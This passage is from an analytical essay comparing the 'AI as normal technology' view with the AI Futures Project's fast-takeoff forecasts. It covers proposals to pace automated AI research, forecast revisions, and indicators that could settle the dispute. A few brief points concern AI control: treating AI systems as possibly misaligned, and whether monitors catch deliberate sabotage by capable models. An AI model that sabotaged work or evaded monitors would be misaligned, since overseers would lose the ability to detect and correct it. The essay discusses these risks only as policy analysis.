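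Repairs spread slowly, which is a good reason to fund them, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, but money alone may not keep defenders ahead. In their reply, they suggest that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislators, several agencies and many private organisations to work together, which the US government does badly. Restricting a handful of AI companies, by contrast, may take only an order from the president. They predict that governments that don't invest in resilience soon will be forced into restrictions that cost more and work less well.

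### Slowing the research loop

The measures favoured by people who worry about takeoff apply much earlier. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out that they were asking for mechanisms that governments and companies could use later, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

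The signatories turned to government because AI companies face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might be better off if all of them slowed down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was making the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

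*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly answers that objection by proposing legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the benefits of AI are too great.

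His most distinctive proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help develop future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the wait, the company would continue its research with its previous model. If the new model would have made research 20% faster, 60 days of work with the old one would achieve what the new one would have done in 50, so the company would lose ten days. If the new model would have doubled the pace, the company would lose 30 days. This loss would recur with each generation, and each delay would also push back the next model.

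Two groups have estimated the total effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's figures, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a calculation of the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting one large training run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
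| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
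| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of figures are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of takeoff. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's wording might let a company avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide that much time.

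Lifland supports the waiting period but would go much further. The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe could take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. It therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind. The group would rather regulate domestically by capping the computing power used for AI research than by blocking models with inadequate safeguards.

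*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, came out on the same day as Amodei's plan and proposes a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to show that they have adequate safeguards before each step up. The limits would change over time.

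They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability a model assigns to the word that actually comes next, its perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p. A model that always assigns the correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to 1/4 lowers the perplexity to 4, so lower scores are better. The measure is precise, but predicting text is only part of what makes a model good at research.

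Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit that moves can still slow a company down, as long as someone other than the company decides when to move it.

### If takeoff is faster or slower than expected

If governments follow Narayanan and Kapoor and takeoff turns out to be fast, most of the spending on resilience would not be wasted. Whistleblower protection would be especially valuable, since employees may be the first to notice a dangerous internal model. The bigger problem would be lost time. In *AI 2027*, nine months separate the superhuman coder from superintelligence. A government that waited for clear evidence would have to recognise the change, agree on a response and put it into effect in about that time. Kapoor and Narayanan's own description of American policymaking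 makes such a quick response hard to imagine.

Open-weight models are a more serious problem. A government can repeal a rule or appoint a single regulator, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. So the promise to change course is least reliable for the measures that most need it. It would be more credible if governments prepared the means to slow AI research before they needed them, as the July letter asks.

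If governments instead try to slow the research loop and takeoff turns out to be slow, the letter would have taken up some research and diplomatic effort. The waiting period would also do little harm, because it holds back research most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next. Companies could still sell the new model in the meantime, so hospitals and programmers would lose nothing directly. The risk assessments and inside evaluators would take up staff time, but they would also produce the kind of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

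A government power to block models is a bigger risk. Officials might misjudge the danger or abuse the power, and large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Judged by Kapoor and Narayanan's three features, though, blocking an internal training run is less extraordinary than blocking a product. Legislation would authorise it and the restriction would fall on the company creating the risk, so only precaution remains as an objection. Blocking a public release because criminals might misuse the model is much closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan oppose. If AI companies negotiated limits among themselves, the market leaders would be writing rules for their future competitors, which is another problem the two care about.

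The AI Futures Project's pause would do the most harm if AI is a normal technology. Years without AI research could delay useful medicines and products to prevent a danger that never existed, and enforcement would require international control of a kind that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unworkable. But they also hold that diffusion is the main bottleneck, and Narayanan has said that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. On that view, a short delay at the frontier would postpone few benefits, since society would still be absorbing existing models. Their strongest objection to slowing AI research is therefore the power it would give to governments and leading companies, and that objection applies far more to licences and a long pause than to a 60-day wait.

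## What the two sides agree on and what would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor would put effort into hospitals and regulators, and the AI Futures Project would put it into slowing AI research, but the two teams predict much the same things for the next few years. They discovered this in July 2025 at a workshop on automated AI research held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Kapoor, Nicholas Carlini and *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen spent two days there looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint article, which members of both teams revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November.

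### The joint article

Much of the agreement depends on what the article calls strong AGI, meaning AI that learns, adapts, works on its own and cooperates at least as well as the best people, so it can do virtually everything they can, faster and more cheaply. Both teams expect AI to behave as a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that automating one part of AI research will make another part the bottleneck, so research will speed up but not dramatically, and that industries will hand over tasks slowly as they come to trust the results. Both teams also agree that things will not be normal at all if a company develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

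Both teams thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might beat human experts on every benchmark the leading companies were then reporting. They also wrote that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

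Some of this already looks too cautious. AI has since solved important open problems in mathematics. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of improvement has about doubled, which is close to what the company's safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress". Strong AGI hasn't arrived, so both teams may have underestimated how much could happen before it does.

Both teams want developers to disclose how they keep their models safe, and they want independent auditors to evaluate systems regularly during training as well as at the end. They support stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for independent researchers. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current AI should have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They agree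 that rapid gains in capability would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if they happened in secret.

The points about auditing and secrecy matter most to a safety planner. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks arise in deployment rather than development. Yet an auditor who inspects a half-trained model acts before deployment, as does a government that makes companies reveal their latest capability trends and safety incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor can support such measures without expecting an intelligence explosion, because they think transparency helps even if AI never improves itself. Planners who want outsiders to monitor automated AI research therefore already have the support of its best-known sceptics.

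### Why a middle ground is hard to find

The two teams still disagree about what happens after those few years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen see today's models as forerunners of strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan said in Asterisk that nobody will build strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by making language models larger. They think it would have to develop through feedback from real use, which limits how fast that can happen. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The teams also disagree about whether people could control superhuman AI without aligning it.

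In their September 2025 guide, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that it is hard to find a middle ground between their essay and *AI 2027*. The guide restates their thesis as a causal account, in which a long chain of steps separates a more capable model from any effect on society. This helps explain why compromising on dates, for example by expecting superintelligence in 2045, does not produce a middle ground. Someone who does so still has to decide whether an AI company can complete those steps by improving its models, or whether hospitals, courts and voters have to complete them.

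A causal account is also hard to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor call theirs a very weak claim, which many readers find almost tautological, and they say its core includes no specific predictions about AI's effects. A claim that weak is compatible with nearly any measurement of AI progress. For the same reason, it isn't enough by itself to show that an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

Even the AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown shows how far apart the two sides are. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group published in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. But parts of this resemble the normal technology programme. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said the world would be much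 better off if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last. He also thinks that AI frozen at today's level would still transform society over 20 years on the scale of the internet, which is close to Narayanan's estimate.

In Plan A, countries let AI reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and then hold it there, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect an economy to take far longer to absorb such systems. A verified halt to automated AI research would therefore remove the most urgent part of the dispute, but the two sides would still disagree about how quickly AI spreads through the economy.

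### From "even if" to "unless and until"

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument that AI's impact will be slow would apply no matter how fast AI methods progressed. In the July 2026 keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones. On its own, the new wording sounds like a retreat from the 2025 position.

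The rest of the keynote makes it look more like a clarification. Narayanan said he was not "particularly losing sleep" over recursive self-improvement, and that nothing an AI company does in a laboratory will put everyone out of work, which restates the April argument. The exception wasn't new either, since the guide had already conceded in a footnote that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan also defines the discontinuity by its effects, so a company could automate all its research without triggering the exception, as long as the rest of the world kept absorbing AI slowly.

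Narayanan has moved towards the fast-takeoff view on whether recursive self-improvement could start soon, but not on what would follow. In the guide, he and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere near achieving this. Ten months later, he asked his audience to suppose that someone achieved it within a year, and he described it as achievable in the laboratory.

The "unless and until" condition is still poor guidance for planners, because a fast takeoff would leave them little time to act once the discontinuity was visible. Kapoor and Narayanan's new nonprofit may help because it plans to watch for early signs of recursive self-improvement.

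### How *AI 2027* has held up

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, twice. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, events would take roughly one and a half times as long as in the scenario. Superintelligence, which the scenario places 32 months after its publication, would take 49 months and arrive in May 2029. Because Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow, they moved the end of the takeoff to mid-2030.

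The average conceals large differences:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the best score was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%.
- The scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most.
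- AI was speeding up AI research much less than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much it was helping in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the story.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from their dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the disappointing SWE-bench result. The speed-up of AI research was still far behind the other measures, and it is the most important prediction because the second half of the scenario depends on it. Good results for revenue and computing are weak evidence about whether a takeoff will follow.

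That gap may have narrowed since August. *AI 2027* projects that AI will make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving overall.

The scenario's clearest misses are about people and governments. The survey that the AI Futures Project chose to track public attention to AI showed no increase, and the group has seen no sign that China has merged its AI projects, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noticed the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. They wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that the essay's technical predictions were eerily accurate but its social ones mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo himself acknowledged. This supports their claim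 that nobody can predict a society's response from the technology alone, though an unpredictable response could also be fast.

### Dates that moved both ways

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. The table gives the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland. "Full automation of coding" means that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

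| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in April mainly to the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, which was growing faster than the group had thought. Kokotajlo also decided that full automation would require AI to handle tasks that take a person one year, rather than three. This was a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, rather than a measurement. By July, according to Rodriguez and Cox, his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

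In August the group added a simpler method. It is based on u, the number of times faster AI makes programmers, and the group assumes that the gain, u − 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that u was 2 at the time, that the gain doubles every five months, and that coding is fully automated when u reaches 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation of coding in spring 2028.

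The inputs are weak. METR's second trial suggested that u was between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low. The evidence for rapid doubling comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which u rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the AI Futures Project took the earlier figure from the company's heaviest users of Claude Code and compared a median with a geometric mean.

Even so, cautious inputs don't delay the result much. Starting at 1.2 gives spring 2029, and starting at 1.04 gives spring 2030. A sceptic therefore has to dispute the steady doubling, for example by arguing that the last coding tasks differ in kind from those AI has already learned. In the same update, forecasts based on task length and on the leading AI company's revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the forecasters admit they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed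 their existing views.

Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, but their dates have not converged. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed this out and asked which milestones would settle the difference, Lifland agreed that the situation was somewhat concerning but named no milestone.

Lifland is also very uncertain about takeoff speed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview recorded before the April revision, his median estimate was that superintelligence would arrive two years after the full automation of coding, but he gave roughly a one in five chance that it would take more than ten. He considers slow takeoffs plausible but less pressing, because people could deal with them later. His focus on the fast case is therefore partly a choice about priorities. Evidence that takeoff will probably be slow might not change that focus, and only evidence that a fast takeoff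 is very unlikely would.

### Forecasts from outside the two teams

Other forecasters disagree even more widely. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute polled them in April and May, before most of the year's advances in mathematics.

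Those advances changed the mind of Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His forecast depends on progress in mathematics carrying over to fields where answers are harder to check, which Narayanan doubts.

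Ege Erdil called an intelligence explosion implausible in 2025. In a November 2026 debate hosted by Patel, he gave about a 20% chance that one would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. A 20% chance would still justify a good deal of preparation.

### Why the same evidence leaves experts divided

*When AI Builds AI*, the CSET workshop report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), offers an explanation for such a wide range. Participants talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. Some pictured AI taking over more and more of the research until people had nothing left to do, a process that could end in an explosion of AI progress or fizzle out. Others pictured AI automating some kinds of work but leaving a lasting bottleneck elsewhere. In a third picture, the work itself would expand, and people would move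 on to new kinds of contribution whenever AI mastered the old ones.

A single measurement can fit all of these views. If AI does 60% of research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 2.5 times as fast. If AI then learns more of the remaining tasks, the human share might fall to 20% and later to 10%, making research five and then ten times as fast. If it can't learn them, the speedup stays at 2.5 times. Someone who measures a 2.5-fold speedup today can't tell which will happen.

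Toner and colleagues also found that each camp can explain away contrary evidence. When AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic takes this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames poor software tools, which they expect companies to fix soon. When AI automates a larger share of research tasks, the sceptic can say that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check. These replies are reasonable, but either camp could keep giving its own indefinitely. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Most participants nevertheless agreed that one was possible and that governments and companies should start preparing.

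Each side could say beforehand which results would count against it, choosing from the workshop's list of indicators. AI companies could publish how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, which would show how far managers trust AI's research judgment. They could also record whether their researchers keep taking on new kinds of work as AI takes over their existing tasks.

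Toner and colleagues rank research skills from engineering, through conducting experiments and generating ideas, up to setting a research direction. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for generating ideas or setting direction, though tests such as *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* have since begun to cover ideas. They warn that evidence of success at the highest-level skills may appear only shortly before full automation. How quickly AI progresses through the lower-level skills could give an earlier signal.

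A separate question is whether an AI that can automate AI research would be good at everything else. If it still needed large amounts of data or years of trial and error in each new field, major effects outside the company would come some time after automation inside it, and governments could use that time to respond. If it learned new fields quickly from little data, governments might have almost no time.

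The table lists the main questions whose answers would move one side towards the other. Neither side has set numerical thresholds for most of them, so several entries are inferences from the two sides' arguments.

| Question | Normal technology view expects | Fast-takeoff view expects | Measurement that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will people keep an essential part of AI research? | Yes, and new kinds of human work will keep appearing | No, AI will match the best researchers soon after it masters coding | Tests on unpublished, open-ended research problems; the share of computing used for experiments designed by AI |
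| Will faster research keep accelerating? | No, each gain will run into the next bottleneck | Yes, each gain will help produce the next one sooner | Repeated independent estimates of a company's pace, broken down by type of research |
| Can better software make up for a shortage of chips? | Only partly, because experiments are expensive | Largely, at least for long enough to cause a takeoff | Experiments that vary computing power while the number of researchers stays the same |
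| Will skill at AI research carry over to other fields? | Slowly, because each field needs its own data and trials | Quickly, because better AI will learn from less data | The amount of data and practice a new model needs to learn an unfamiliar job |
| When will AI become dependable at everyday tasks? | Much later than ten years from 2025 | Probably within ten years of 2025, plausibly within five | Repeated attempts at real tasks on live websites, counting the worst failures as well as the average |
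| How fast will organisations change once AI matches top experts? | Over decades | Within a few years | The share of important work that organisations let AI do without supervision |
| Can people control a highly capable AI without knowing its aims? | Yes, with several layers of ordinary safeguards | Not once AI is well beyond human level | The share of deliberate sabotage that monitors catch, tracked as models improve |
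| Can serious harm begin before a model's release? | Rarely, because risks arise mainly in deployment | Yes, during training or internal use | Compulsory reports of incidents inside AI companies |
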